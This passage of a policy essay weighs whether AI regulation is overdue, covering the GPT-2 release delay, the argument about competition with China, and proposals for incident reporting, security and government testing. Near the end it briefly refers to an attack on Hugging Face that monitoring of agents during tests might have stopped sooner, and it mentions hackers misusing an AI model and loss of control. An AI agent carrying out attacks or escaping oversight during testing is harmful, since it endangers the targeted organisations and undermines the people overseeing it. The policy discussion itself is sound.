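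Some groups support regulation in general but find each bill premature. TechTarget's *Experts call for AI regulation during Senate hearing* reports that the U.S. Chamber of Commerce called for AI regulation in March 2023. The next year, the Chamber asked Newsom to veto SB 1047.

Past alarms are the most awkward evidence for advocates of action. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2, fearing that people would use it to produce fake news and spam. It released the model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Amodei, a research leader at OpenAI when it withheld GPT-2, warned the Senate in 2023 that within three years AI could give people the ability to carry out large biological attacks. Those three years have passed without any publicly known attack of that kind, although he was predicting the ability, not an attack.

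The GPT-2 delay set OpenAI back nine months and did the public little harm, so it was a minor mistake. The fear behind it was also more premature than wrong, since later models did make fake text and fraud much easier. Some dangers have already become real. Veiga (2026), in *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*, recalls that in 2025 hackers used Anthropic's AI to attack about 30 companies and government agencies, and that Anthropic linked the hackers to the Chinese state. Still, AI developers have been poor at judging when a danger will arrive, which is a reason to distrust any rule that depends on a date.

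### China

The argument about China would still apply if every other objection failed. Johnson said in September that a moratorium would make America lose its edge over China, with "serious national security implications", according to an NPR report on NEPM's website. The full argument is that AI brings military and economic power, that China will keep building it, and that an American slowdown would leave the world with the same dangers and a less accountable government in the lead. Anyone who believes that superintelligence is close should take this argument more seriously than a sceptic does, because the advantage at stake would be larger.

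How much a rule would help China catch up depends on the rule. Requiring incident reports would barely slow American companies, since each report takes a few people a few days to write. Requiring companies to protect their models from theft would hold China back, because a thief gets the benefit of the research without paying for it. Amodei's proposed waiting period of 60 to 90 days would use up much of the American lead if that lead is only a few months, and people on both sides rarely say how long they think it is. A halt that applied only to Americans would give up the lead.

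Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, replies that neither country benefits from a system that is out of control (Scripps News). He is right about the outcome, but a government that thinks loss of control is unlikely may accept that risk to get ahead. His argument is therefore a better reason for the two countries to negotiate than for one of them to stop.

China also regulates AI, which disproves the claim that it has no rules to slow it down. In 2023 Schumer called China's approach "a wake-up call" for the United States, according to The Christian Science Monitor, and Warner told Reuters that Chinese safety programmes could be one model for American ones. But many of China's rules restrict the political content AI may produce, so they are poor evidence that it would accept limits on its best models' capabilities. Oh reports that Beijing has denounced the call for a slowdown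 as a Cold War attempt to preserve American dominance.

Oh also doubts that the nuclear treaties can teach us much about regulating AI. Governments build nuclear weapons in large plants that inspectors can find, while private companies develop AI in smaller buildings. The data centres that train frontier models are still hard to hide because they use so much electricity. The bigger problem is that an inspector can't tell from outside what the computers are doing. Until somebody solves that problem, the China argument is a good reason to reject a halt by the United States alone, but not to reject reporting, security and testing.

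### Which rules are overdue

The *International AI Safety Report* calls the general problem an "evidence dilemma". If governments act on early evidence, their measures may be useless or unnecessary, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, a danger that emerges quickly may find them unprepared. The report describes two ways to reduce the dilemma. Governments and companies can agree in advance on precautions that take effect when tests find a certain ability, or developers can be required to show that a model is safe before they release it. Both require someone to test the models and share the results, so the first step is to collect better evidence.

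Congress discussed AI risks in time to act but didn't legislate. Researchers had discussed loss of control for decades, and Altman testified before the Senate less than six months after ChatGPT appeared, so the claim that the debate came too late is weak.

The claim that action is overdue is much stronger for federal rules on incident reports, whistleblowers and government testing, which I think were due by 2024. Lawmakers had heard the case for outside checks by the summer of 2023, and these rules would have done little harm if the danger turned out to be exaggerated. They also take years to set up, as the 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks shows, so a law passed in 2024 might only now be working properly. California's law fills part of the gap, but it doesn't give federal officials the right to test a model.

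A reporting law alone would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, but a duty to monitor agents during tests might have stopped it sooner. Few people were asking for such a duty in 2023, so it is harder to blame Congress for not imposing one. Similarly, reasonable people could oppose the power to suspend a dangerous model as premature until July 2026, but it has been much harder to do so since.

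The evidence doesn't show that a ban on superintelligence or a halt to frontier development is overdue. Either would be overdue only if the higher estimates of the risk of disaster are roughly right and there is a way to include China. If both conditions hold, a halt is very late, but neither the warnings since 1951 nor the history of other technologies can establish that they do.
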